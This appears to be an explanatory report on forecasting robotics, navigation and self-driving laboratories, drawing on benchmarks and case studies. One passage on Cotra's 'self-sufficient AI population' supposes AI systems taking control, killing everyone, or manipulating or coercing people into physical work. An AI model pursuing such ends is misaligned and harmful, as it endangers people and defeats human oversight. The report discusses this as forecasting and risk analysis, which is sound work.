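# Joint forecasting of progress in robotics, automated experimentation and other physical-world AI capabilities

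## What does it mean to forecast physical-world AI capabilities jointly?

A physical-world AI capability is an AI system's ability to use machines to make a specified change in the physical world, such as putting a part in a box, driving a cart across a hospital, or finding out by experiment which of a thousand chemical mixtures works best. Engineers and forecasters usually treat these abilities separately, with different tests and specialists for robot arms, self-driving vehicles and automated laboratories. A joint forecast covers several capabilities at once and how they depend on one another. Very few such forecasts have been published for physical-world AI, and most of the methods for making them come from other fields.

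### A laboratory that runs for a week

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that searched for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive a reaction (here, making hydrogen from water). According to the university's announcement, *Experiment too big?*, the robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, working for 172 of the 192 hours. It travelled 2.17 km between instruments, made about 6,500 manipulations and found a mixture roughly six times as active as the ones it started from. The table lists what such a run needs and who or what supplied it, based mostly on the paper's technical supplement.

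| What the run needed | What the machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Search software picked each batch from over 98 million possible experiments | Defined the space of mixtures to search |
| Handling of labware | An arm gripped vials, racks and cartridges of powder | Checked for malformed vials beforehand |
| Movement between instruments | A wheeled base drove between eight stations using a laser map | Fixed reference cubes at the stations |
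| Measurement | A gas chromatograph measured the hydrogen in each vial | Repeated the best result by hand under a different lamp |
| Recovery from errors | Software checked whether the arm had placed things correctly | Watched by camera and reset many faults remotely |
| Supplies and repair | Software counted the stock and texted an operator when it ran low | Loaded vials and racks, and reworked hardware and software as faults showed up |

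"Unstaffed" is therefore a loose word for this laboratory. Its storage stations held 624 vials (39 racks of 16), slightly too few for 688 experiments without reloading. Later campaigns look similar. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, reviewed laboratory automation for places where nobody can walk in and help. They describe a robot that spent 111 days optimising a cell-growing procedure while people prepared and loaded materials, took samples and acquired the images. They point out that the number of days a campaign lasts does not measure how long the machines ran without help.

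Most automated laboratories still need a person to recover from faults. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) staged three common faults: a transfer that stops halfway, a vial holder missing at the start, and a dropped vial. A person then fixed them by steering the robot arm from a workstation with a 3D mouse. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory that a remote AI agent can run, but a technician must set up the robot before any campaign begins, and the software calls for a human when the same fault occurs twice in a row.

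Those faults are at least easy to notice. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) warns about less obvious ones, such as an instrument drifting out of calibration, which can spoil many runs before anyone realizes. A person in the room might have caught the drift.

One exception is the robot in *A Framework for Closed-Loop Robotic Assembly, Alignment and Self-Recovery* (2026), which built a working laser cavity from scattered parts and restored it after disturbances with no human help. But that is one specialised job. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) judged that, as of January 2025, most automated experiments had almost no ability to keep themselves running as materials ran out and equipment wore down. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes sustained operation in a restricted domain, which seems about right for the week-long runs.

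### The capabilities involved

The Liverpool case draws on four capabilities. Manipulation means using a robot to grasp, move, assemble or otherwise handle objects. Navigation means getting a machine, such as a wheeled base, a car or a drone, from place to place without a driver. Machine operation means running equipment, which involves setting an instrument, starting it, reading its output and stopping it safely. Automated experimentation means using machines to choose and carry out experiments. Its fullest form is the self-driving lab, where software chooses the next experiment based on earlier results and automated equipment carries it out.

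The boundaries between these capabilities are not always clear. The software of the Liverpool gas chromatograph had no programming interface, so the engineers simulated mouse clicks and had the robot press a physical button on the instrument, which meant that operating the machine required manipulation.

Other writers divide the field differently, which matters when comparing figures. In *Physical AI*, a primer for policymakers, VerWey (2026) uses "physical AI" for systems that perceive, reason about and act on the physical world, and "embodied AI" more narrowly for systems with a body. He notes that the leading international robotics association leaves drones and autonomous cars out of its definition of a robot, so its statistics exclude much of navigation. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) reserves "AI scientist" for a system that also forms and revises hypotheses.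 A self-driving lab doesn't need to do this, because it searches a space that people have already defined.

Two robots that look identical can work in quite different ways. A scripted industrial robot follows a programmed path. An engineer enters the position of a vial, and the arm goes there, closes its gripper and lifts, whether or not the vial has moved. Wu and colleagues observe that laboratories often hard-code their arms like this and depend on precise fixtures to keep every object in place. The Liverpool robot used a refined version of this approach. It used a laser map to bring its base within 10 mm of a target, but placing a vial required a precision better than 0.5 mm. So the arm touched a fixed cube at six points to locate the station to within 0.12 mm, then worked from stored positions without using a camera to find anything.

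Developers pretrain a robot foundation model on broad data, typically including recordings of many robots doing many tasks, and then adapt it to control robots on particular tasks. Such a model commonly takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs the next small movement. Nobody has to enter the vial's position, because the image already contains it. In principle the robot can then cope with a vial two centimetres to the left, or with a kind of vial that was absent from its training data. Success on objects, places or tasks outside the training data is called transfer, and it is the main advantage these models have over scripts. They are less reliable, however, than a script with good fixtures, which rarely misses. In direct control, a general-purpose language model chooses the robot's movements step by step, without a robot-specific model. VerWey wrote in February 2026 that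 robots still did best on the discrete tasks their makers had designed them for.

### Separate forecasts and joint forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that by 2030 robots will reliably handle labware they have never met before. That is a forecast of one capability. Suppose she adds a 50% chance that by the same date laboratory software will recover from most faults unaided. She now has a set of two separate forecasts, and she still cannot give the chance of a world with both. (The numbers here are purely illustrative.) For that she needs one more quantity:

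P(handling and recovery) = P(handling) × P(recovery, given handling)

If the two are independent, the last term is 0.5 and the answer is 25%. If she thinks the same advance in machine vision would deliver both, she might put the last term at 0.9, which raises the answer to 45%. Her separate forecasts are the same in both cases, so a joint forecast also has to state how the two depend on each other.

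That statement is useful even to someone who doesn't care about the combined figure. If the chance of recovery is 90% when handling arrives, it must be 10% when handling doesn't, because the overall chance is 50%. News about robot hands is therefore also evidence about fault recovery, and she should revise both forecasts together.

A conjunctive milestone is reached only when several conditions are all met. Running a laboratory for a week without people is one example, with at least the six conditions in the table. A component score is the result of testing one capability alone, while an integration test requires one system to complete a whole task that needs several. Results on the two can differ greatly. At Liverpool in mid-2019, the robot caused errors in at most about one sample in 1,000, but the whole workflow failed about once in 200, most often because of the powder dispenser. A forecast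 based only on the robot's error rate would have predicted five times the actual running time between stoppages.

Forecasting also differs from monitoring, which means measuring the present repeatedly in the same way. Forecasting means assigning probabilities to what later measurements will show. Burger and colleagues monitored their errors, which fell from 1.5% of samples to about 0.5% between May and July 2019, and made a rough forecast that further work might reduce the figure to 0.2%. Errors per sample is an adequate measure within a single laboratory, but comparing a laboratory with a warehouse robot requires a more general unit. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate.

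A forecaster also has to specify whether a forecast is about capability (what a system can do) or deployment (how widely people use it). The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives an example in his debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The robots worked, so a forecast of capability would have been right, but his forecast of deployment was badly wrong. The company has grown a good deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, which Lee tentatively attributes to reliability, maintenance labour and thin margins.

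### Co-movement and convergence

Co-movement means that several capabilities improve over the same period, whatever the cause. Convergence means that capabilities developed separately become available in one working system. Either can happen without the other, though people easily confuse them.

Over five years, robot arms could get much better at handling unfamiliar objects while laboratory software gets much better at choosing experiments. This would be co-movement, because both capabilities improve. They would not have converged, however, if the better arms went to warehouses and the better software went to laboratories where technicians still load the plates. King describes a similar situation. Laboratory automation has focused on reliability in carefully arranged settings and general robotics on flexibility in messy ones, and he thinks this separation has slowed progress. He argues that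 machines can already perform the individual components of science and that the remaining problem is integration.

The Liverpool laboratory shows that convergence does not require co-movement. The team bought its arm and mobile base from one supplier, its powder dispenser from another and its gas chromatograph from a third. They built some equipment themselves and spent much of their effort making the whole system robust. None of this required the parts to be improving at the time. An analyst watching benchmark curves for arms, vehicles and search algorithms would have had no reason to expect the laboratory in 2020 rather than another year.

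This kind of integration takes a lot of engineering, and somebody usually has to redo it for the next experiment. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that AI agents can propose new experiments, but existing self-driving labs run only the procedures their builders had in mind. Their system designs and configures the laboratory as well as operating it, and they tested it on a real synthesis of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals). One demonstration can't establish that the approach generalises, but if it does, convergence would follow component progress more closely than it has so far.

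### Who wants joint forecasts

Economic planners want to know when machines could fill jobs, and few physical jobs require only one capability. The reasons VerWey gives for governments' interest include dangerous work, military uses, and expected labour shortages in manufacturing, logistics and healthcare. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that a country leading in both AI and robotics could eventually gain a decisive economic and military advantage if automated industry began to expand itself quickly.

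Biosecurity analysts have a narrower worry, which is that a facility combining experimental planning with autonomous handling could remove an obstacle to harmful laboratory work. Such work has so far required manual skill as well as knowledge. The research note *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* asks how likely it is that automated cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, will generate meaningful threats. It also suggests that a system able to operate biological laboratories autonomously might already pose catastrophic risks. It raises both as research questions and gives no estimates.

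The most ambitious use of joint forecasting is to predict when AI systems could maintain themselves without human labour. In January 2026, Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence proposed forecasting a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. This is an extreme conjunctive milestone because mining, chipmaking, construction and repair would all have to work at once.

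Cotra chose it because, she argues, AI systems that killed everyone while they still relied on human maintenance would also end their own existence, so they would have to become self-sufficient first. But she allows that AI systems might take control while still depending on people for physical work, or might manipulate or coerce some people into doing it. A late date for self-sufficiency therefore doesn't guarantee safety before that date.

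Cotra thinks the milestone is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, with a median estimate of about fifty years. They disagree partly about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra suspects it is their "brains", as she thinks was true of self-driving cars, and notes that factories already make thousands of robot bodies. Lee points to hands that lack human touch and to the cost of repair, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a worker. They also disagree about the last few per cent of each job. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of the work with a person nearby to do the rest, which would still take a great many people because that work is scattered across mines, forests and telephone poles. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the remaining work too.

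Neither forecaster in this disagreement has much data, and both acknowledge it. Cotra's ten-year figure assumes that physical and software automation will advance in parallel, with rising general intelligence helping both, so it is a joint forecast with strong positive dependence built in. Anyone who doubts that dependence should arrive at a later date, even if they agree with her about each part. She also allows for a route through radically new technology, such as microscopic self-replicating machines, which a forecast based on robots would miss.

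In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra grades such milestones by what would happen to a sector's output without its human workers. At "adequacy", the machines would produce at least something on their own. At "parity", removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. She defines these grades for whole sectors, but the test also works for a single laboratory. The Liverpool laboratory would have fallen short of adequacy because it would have stopped in about a week with nobody to load vials. Cotra would like someone to map how many people AI production as a whole still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today, and to track the number as it shrinks.

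## How capable are robots at handling objects, and how is it measured?

More than 4.3 million industrial robots operate worldwide, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited in *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026). Most follow a script, as the Liverpool arm did, and succeed because engineers have arranged everything around them. Their number is therefore a poor guide to how soon robots will be able to handle objects that nobody has arranged.

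*Where Autonomy Works* (2026), a survey for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, is a better guide. Rivière and Denain judged the best-performing robot of any shape on each of 14 tasks in industry, households and navigation. They excluded machines that follow scripts or that a person steers remotely (teleoperation).

### Fourteen tasks in five classes

Rivière and Denain asked how often robots succeed at each task, how fast they are next to a person, what they cost, and whether they show transfer to new objects and places. They then put the task in one of five classes:

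- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task, and the core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: most of the required abilities work in controlled settings with reasonable reliability.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the job in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
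- Production deployment: robots do the job commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

| Task | Class | Reliability | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place varied warehouse items | Production | Over 99%, by roboticists' estimates | Close to human | Thousands of item types, in settings built for the robot |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% over one hour | About 4 times slower | None shown |
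| Insert small objects such as keys | Significant limits | Often low or unclear | 3 to 5 times slower | None shown |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Full task never attempted | 27 seconds per plug in an easier test | No evidence |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Robot positions planks only | No figure | None shown |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts, 75% on harder items | About 5 times slower on towels, 20 on an inside-out T-shirt | 50 new items in a new home |
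| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow | New homes and items |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills, and water on leaves | Within 2 times human | None shown |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits | Many cases needed a remote operator | About 10 times slower | None shown |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Parts shown separately | Varies by part | Claimed for some parts |
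| Cook simple meals | Early research | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | None shown |
| Manoeuvre underwater | Production | Probably well above 99% | 1.5 knots | Works in uncontrolled water |
| Deliver food | Pilot | High, though wheeled robots sometimes get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels | Small zones only |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot | No direct measurements | Up to about 4 km/h | Mostly untested |

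Robots have worked outside the laboratory on all three navigation tasks but on only one of the eleven handling tasks. The exact proportions don't mean much, because Rivière and Denain chose the tasks partly for economic relevance and partly because there were enough demonstrations to judge them. The wording of a task also affects its class. Cooking is in the lowest class, although robots have made omelettes and sandwiches, because the task includes learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Watering plants is one class higher because robots have done the whole job from beginning to end, although in one demonstration the robot poured water on the leaves.

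Warehouse picking is the one handling task in commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items between storage pods and compartments and adjusts its grip for anything from a book to a bag of sweets. It works in a zone without people and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. The reliability figure of over 99%, and possibly 99.9%, comes from interviews with roboticists. That is weaker evidence than a published log of failures, but companies would be unlikely to keep paying for machines that mishandled one item in twenty.

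How well robots fold laundry depends heavily on how varied the items are. A model from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help and with 99.4% success, or about five failures. DYNA's robot also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed the quality check. But towels and napkins are simple and uniform. Physical Intelligence, which builds robot foundation models, reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but only 75% on harder items such as jeans. Laundry therefore counts as "validated in lab" even though a robot already folds towels for paying customers.

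The cable task is to connect at least three kinds of cable inside a PC case so that the computer boots. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of connector with 100% success, but the connectors were rigid and the sockets were easy to reach. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that humanoid robots can plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. If that is right, robots can already do a difficult version of the job when a factory has set up the work for them, though a cramped PC case with poor visibility is harder.

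Furniture assembly is further off. The robot must build a piece it has never trained on and take no more than four times as long as a person. The closest attempt was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. It handled one kind of plank, and the last plank had purpose-built handles.

Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain don't think speed is the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This argument is convincing only at the fast end of the range, where 20 hours of robot work equals nearly seven hours of human work, compared with two at the slow end. The speed figures are also rough. DYNA's robot supposedly folded napkins at 60% of human speed, but it folded 850 in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds, which implies that a person needs a full minute per napkin.

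Cost varies even more, from $13,500 for a humanoid that waters plants to $130,000 for Figure's humanoid and an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 for Stretch. Rivière and Denain think households would pay around $20,000 for a robot that could fold laundry and clean with better than 90% reliability.

They regard transfer to new objects and settings as the main bottleneck. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Success averaged around 52% across the set of demonstrations that included these tasks. Conventional automation would do better on a single lock in a single place.

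Robot foundation models are the most promising way to transfer skills from one task to another. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model, which it trained further for each task, with specialist models each trained from scratch on one task. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, the pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. Anthropic found that robot-specific models also handle objects far better than a general-purpose language model that controls the robot directly. Even so, robot foundation models are used commercially only for simpler tasks, where purpose-built systems already worked well.

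### Why navigation is ahead

According to Rivière and Denain, navigation works outside the laboratory and most handling doesn't, mainly because handling requires more precision. A robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off course because it usually has some free space around it and can correct its course as it goes. A gripper that closes 10 cm from a glass misses it, and one that is 2 cm off may knock it over. The Liverpool robot's base parked accurately enough for driving but not for placing a vial, so the arm had to locate each station by touch.

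Contact adds to the difficulty of handling objects. A vehicle should touch only the ground, whereas a robot hand has to grip an object firmly enough to hold it without breaking it. Simulators also reproduce movement through space better than they reproduce contact, so developers can train a navigation system in simulation and expect most of its skill to carry over to the real world.

Navigation robots also do well partly because their designers avoid having them handle objects. Autonomous wheelchairs at Narita Airport change floors through a software link to the lifts, so they don't have to press buttons. Research robots that physically operate lifts are at least five times slower than people. The underwater task involves no manipulation.

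Robots often can't do a manipulation task at all, while the limits on navigation restrict where and how long they can work. Delivery robots stay within small zones, some systems need human monitoring, and batteries last about two hours in the best four-legged robots and most high-endurance drones.

### How a manipulation test works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. In manipulation, the system is usually a policy, the software that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In each trial, somebody lays out the objects, the policy runs until it finishes, fails or runs out of time, and a judge or a program marks the result.

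After each trial, the objects have to go back to their starting positions. This takes almost no effort in simulation, but on a real table a person usually has to do it by hand. If a cup ends up a few centimetres from where it stood for the previous policy, the comparison between the two policies is not quite fair. Simulation also allows thousands of trials at little cost. But it only approximates friction, contact and sensor noise, and Chen, Kimble and colleagues warn that good results in simulation often overstate what a system can do in reality.

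Pass-or-fail scoring is the simplest method, but it loses information when most policies fail most of the time. Many benchmarks therefore give partial credit. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* for the BEHAVIOR household tasks ranks entries by a "Q-score", which is essentially the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the robot completes. A robot that puts away three plates out of four might score 0.75, while its full-task success would be zero. Partial credit is good for detecting early progress but less good for measuring usefulness, because someone still has to finish the task.

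A success rate also applies only to the objects, places and pass marks used in the test. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports Stanford's finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. This is consistent with the 95% success rate for folding T-shirts because the two figures cover different tasks. To measure transfer, a tester has to change the objects or the scene and see how far the success rate falls.

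The number of trials also matters, especially for predicting deployment. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9^10 ≈ 35% chance of a perfect score in ten trials. To show with 95% confidence that a policy is at least 99% reliable, a tester needs about 300 successful trials in a row, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. A busy warehouse can collect that many quickly, but a laboratory that resets every scene by hand will rarely run that many for a single task.

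### Why there is no long record

Researchers have worked on benchmarks for manipulation for four decades, but the field still has no widely adopted standard. Chen, Kimble and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between realism, wide access, and assurance that everyone did the same task and reported the results honestly. Standard sets of physical objects, such as the YCB set of household items, are realistic and widely available, but nobody checks that each laboratory followed the instructions. Competitions provide that check, but only for teams that can travel to one place at one time, and the competition conditions are hard to recreate afterwards. Simulation is accessible and easy to check but lacks realism.

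Published results therefore come from different robots doing different tasks. When one group reports 83% on threading shoelaces and another 95% on folding T-shirts, the gap could come from the gripper, the cameras, the amount of training or the difficulty of the task. Developers also tend to choose tasks that suit their demonstration, as with the handles on the Berkeley plank. Much of the evidence is company videos, which are often short, edited and sped up. Rivière and Denain single out Figure's package-sorting video because it ran for an hour without cuts.

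Independent tests are rare partly because they are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that evaluating a robot requires either large-scale simulation or real hardware, and that tests on real hardware must also be reset between trials. Tournaments are one way to reduce the expense. In RoboArena, volunteers run pairs of policies on real robots and judge which did better, and the results are used to give each policy an Elo rating, as in chess. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this approach because it needs few trials and makes it harder to tune a policy to a fixed test.

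But Elo ratings only compare policies with one another. If all of them improved equally, their ratings would stay the same, so a tournament can't measure overall progress unless the organisers keep old policies in the pool. Tournaments are also open to manipulation. Some teams that volunteered to judge RoboArena matches often didn't complete their assigned evaluations.

### Thirty models on the same tasks

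In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed many of these differences by putting 30 robot models into one software framework and testing them on the same 42 simulated tasks with a pair of robot arms. They supplied 100 demonstrations for each training task. For most models, they trained three versions from different random starting points, and each version made 50 attempts at every task. For comparison, three expert operators steered the simulated arms through the same tasks under the same time limits.

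The tasks test five abilities. The table gives the best success rate that any model reached on each, as of 3 July 2026.

| Ability | What the robot has to do | Best model | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (12 tasks) | Cope with new objects, lighting, backgrounds and clutter in half of the trials | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision (8) | For example, insert tubes into narrow holes | 12.0% | 64.0% |
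| Long sequences (8) | For example, sort many objects, passing some between the arms | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory (6) | For example, remember an object that has gone past on a conveyor and pick a match | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open instructions (8) | Use familiar skills for goals that were absent from training | 1.7% | 79.8% |

No model led on all five. The best overall, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, succeeded in 8.8% of its attempts, compared with 76% for the human operators.

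The generalisation tasks also directly measure how well performance transfers to a changed scene. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 22 out of 100, with partial credit, in the familiar scene, but 1.6 when the scene changed, with up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table. Spatial Forcing, which handled the change best, still fell from 21 points to 7. Ranking these two models by their scores in the familiar scene would therefore put them in the wrong order for most practical purposes.

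Many of the precision failures happened because the models did not check whether each step had worked. In a task with a key, many models failed to pass the key from one hand to the other, or to line it up, and then tried to insert it anyway, repeating a learned sequence of movements without reacting to what had happened.

For the real-world half of the benchmark, Chen and colleagues tested ten AI models on 18 tasks, using three types of two-armed robot. Each model attempted each task ten times. Before each attempt, an operator overlaid a transparent picture of the correct layout on the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. Three evaluators then scored the recording under a double-blind procedure. The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, completed 23 of its 180 attempts (12.8%) and scored 22.9 with partial credit.

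That average covers a wide range of results across tasks. π0.5 stacked bowls in six out of ten attempts but never managed to plug in a charger. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 30% to 80%, so the figures for single tasks are rough. Overall success rates are steadier, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points when the entire test was repeated three times for three of the models.

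People steering the same arms completed every attempt, so the arms were good enough for these tasks and the software was not. Cotra, who disagrees with Lee about what holds robots back, would expect this result. But the whole test takes less than three and a half hours, so it doesn't answer Lee's point about wear and repair. It also doesn't cover the many jobs that might need a better hand than these arms have.

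The scores look much worse than the companies' demonstrations, probably for several reasons. The tasks are deliberately hard. The real-world tasks came with about one hour of training data each, while Physical Intelligence collected up to nine hours for most of its demonstrations of key-turning and similar tasks. A verified place on the leaderboard also requires the developer to release the trained model and its code, which discourages companies that keep theirs private. The 30 models don't include π0.6, the Physical Intelligence model that folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. RoboDojo is therefore better treated as a test of models that outsiders can obtain than as a test of the best robots.

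It is less clear how well scores on the simulated half predict scores on the real one. InternVLA-A1 came 17th out of 30 in simulation but second out of ten on real robots, though this isn't a clean test because the two halves use different tasks. NVIDIA reports that rankings on its own simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlate strongly with RoboArena's real-world ratings. Even if that holds generally, a simulator that ranks policies correctly could still give very inaccurate success rates for each one.

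### Tests that laboratories run themselves

RoboDojo makes results comparable by standardising the robots, cameras and lighting. ManipulationNet standardises the objects and rules instead, and lets any laboratory use its own robot. Its organisers send out standard kits, or files for 3D printing where precision matters less, and committee members judge all the recordings centrally.

One kit contains steel pegs in five shapes and a transparent plastic board with holes for each shape at four clearances: 3 mm, 1 mm, 0.1 mm and 0.02 mm. This gives 20 combinations of increasing difficulty, so the test should stay useful longer than one that robots either pass or fail. The Liverpool arm, which located its stations to within 0.12 mm, probably couldn't insert pegs at the two tightest clearances by position alone. The transparent board also makes the holes hard for cameras to see.

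In the cable task, the organisers' server sends the robot a route for threading a cable around clips and pegs. In the grasping task, the robot clears scenes of five household objects. The judges record the share of objects removed, the share of grasps that succeed and the time taken. Other tasks involve easy handling and test whether the robot understands instructions, for example by having it build an arrangement of coloured blocks from a picture.

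Because the organisers aren't in the room, much of the design is meant to prevent cheating. When a team starts a trial, the software immediately registers it on the server. Each team gets a limited number of trials per period. The server then issues a random code, which the team must hold up to a separate camera to show that the recording is new. At unpredictable moments during the trial, the server requests a hash of the current video frame, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image. The committee later checks the uploaded video against these fingerprints.

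This makes it hard to fake a success, but teams can still choose which runs to submit. Chen, Kimble and colleagues say that immediate registration is meant to stop teams from submitting only their best performances. Yet under ManipulationNet's instructions, a team can discard a run it is unhappy with before uploading it. The cap on trials may limit this. But unless the organisers publish the number of discarded runs, readers of the leaderboard cannot distinguish a robot that succeeds every time from one that succeeded on its third attempt.

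The rules also allow any method of control, including a human operator. ManipulationNet's website, *Benchmarking Robotic Manipulation*, announces that the first submission completed all the tasks on one of the project's assembly boards using a multi-fingered hand steered by a person. This is useful evidence about the hand but almost none about autonomy. The preliminary baseline results in *ManipulationNet* have a different limitation, because the researchers built each method for a single task. A forecaster would need to separate human-controlled, specialised and general-purpose entries before inferring any trend from the leaderboard.

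### What newer results would change

Epoch's classes describe robots' capabilities as of February 2026. RoboDojo's results date from July, but none of those results would move a task up a class. The two sources overlap most closely on inserting small objects. In RoboDojo, the best model succeeded in 12% of simulated precision trials, and π0.5 inserted real tubes in one attempt out of ten. Both results fit Epoch's "significant limits in lab" class.

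Rivière and Denain classed bedroom tidying as validated largely because π0.5 had worked in homes and with items that were absent from its training data. In RoboDojo, the same model lost 72% of its simulated score when the scene changed, and on a real robot it completed the task of putting objects into a basket only once in ten attempts. RoboDojo did not retest tidying, and its demonstrations came mostly from one standard scene, whereas Physical Intelligence had trained its version of the model on data from about 104 homes. The most likely explanation is that π0.5's ability to handle new settings depended heavily on the variety of its training data. This is a reason to trust the "validated" rating less for tidying than for folding towels, which robots have done commercially for months.

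Companies also announce and deploy robots without entering any benchmark, so a task's class can become outdated even if the leaderboards don't change. Package sorting is the closest to moving up a class, because it would become a pilot if one warehouse used such a robot for real work. Inserting small objects is further away, and would first require a robot that can reliably open unfamiliar locks.

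## How far has automated experimentation come, and how is it measured?

A self-driving lab needs less dexterity than a household robot because its builders can decide where every rack and instrument stands. King traces such labs back to Eve, a drug-discovery system from 2015 that screened compounds, learned from the results and selected the next ones to test. Most self-driving labs resemble Eve more than they resemble Adam, an earlier machine that studied yeast genes. Adam started from competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

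### The loop, step by step

A self-driving lab repeats the same steps until it reaches its target or uses up its budget.

| Step | What software and machines do well | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an experiment | Pick the next recipe from a very large set | Decide what to optimise and which settings may vary |
| Turn it into a protocol | Write robot code for well-documented procedures | Describe the equipment and check the plan |
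| Execute | Repeat fixed movements, including overnight | Load supplies and clear many of the faults |
| Measure | Process standard signals and flag some failed samples | Confirm unfamiliar results |
| Update | Refit a statistical model to all the results so far | Judge whether the goal still makes sense |
| Repeat | Start the next round when the result is a single number | Often design the next round when the result needs interpreting |

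Almost all self-driving labs choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation, according to Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict a score, with an uncertainty, for each untried recipe. Under one common rule, the lab adds the two and tests the recipe with the highest total. Suppose recipe A has a predicted score of 70, give or take 2, and recipe B has 65, give or take 10. The totals are 72 and 75, so the lab tries B, which looks slightly worse but could turn out much better. If B then scores only 55, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and the search probably moves back towards A.

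A person or program then has to convert the recipe into instructions for a robot. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on this step. Each model wrote code for a common liquid-handling robot to carry out a standard laboratory procedure, and a program graded the code against a list of criteria, with partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored a perfect 1.00 in all ten of their runs, while nine human experts averaged 0.20.

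The experts had a doctorate in biology or similar experience, at least two years of Python, and up to five hours for the task. They didn't need to have programmed this kind of robot, so an experienced automation engineer would probably have done better. The procedure and the robot's programming manual are public, which helps a language model. Still, model-written code has worked outside the simulator. An older model, o4-mini-high, wrote scripts for a real robot, and all three experiments gave the correct product. A human assistant photographed the robot's deck, told the model where the materials were and passed back any error messages.

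Measurement is hard to automate because the most obvious quantity to measure can be misleading. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent control of a chemical analysis instrument and a plate of 28 small samples, 24 of which tested different conditions for making a known dye. Some conditions used up nearly all the starting material but produced little dye, so a lab that measured only consumption would have chosen poor conditions. The agent identified the dye, flagged two samples that had failed to transfer and ranked the conditions. Its ranking matched one from conventional software, and chemists confirmed its interpretations.

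Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues say that a person is still needed in every round to go from analysing results to designing the next experiment. This seems to conflict with two decades of automated labs that choose their next experiments themselves. The likely explanation is that those labs reduce each result to a score, which an optimiser can use directly, whereas a chemist looking at an ambiguous signal has to decide what it means before it can be scored.

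Their agent took over some of this judgement within limits that a researcher had approved. In nearly eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. But when the researcher wanted to raise the limit from 20 runs to 30, the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so somebody edited the record directly, bypassing the approval process.

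### Robots that handle labware

Before a robot foundation model can replace a laboratory's pre-programmed robot arms, its training data will have to include glassware, instruments and liquids, which are rare in recordings of household tasks.

*LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated such data in simulation, kept only the successful demonstrations, and trained a model on them together with recordings of real robots. The model was then tested on six simulated laboratory tasks, with 120 attempts at each. Its average success rate was 71.1%, compared with 63.3% for the next best model, Physical Intelligence's π0. It pressed a button every time and transported a beaker in 86% of attempts, but picked up labware in only 49% and poured liquid in 43%. Pouring is difficult partly because the model gets no feedback on the liquid level.

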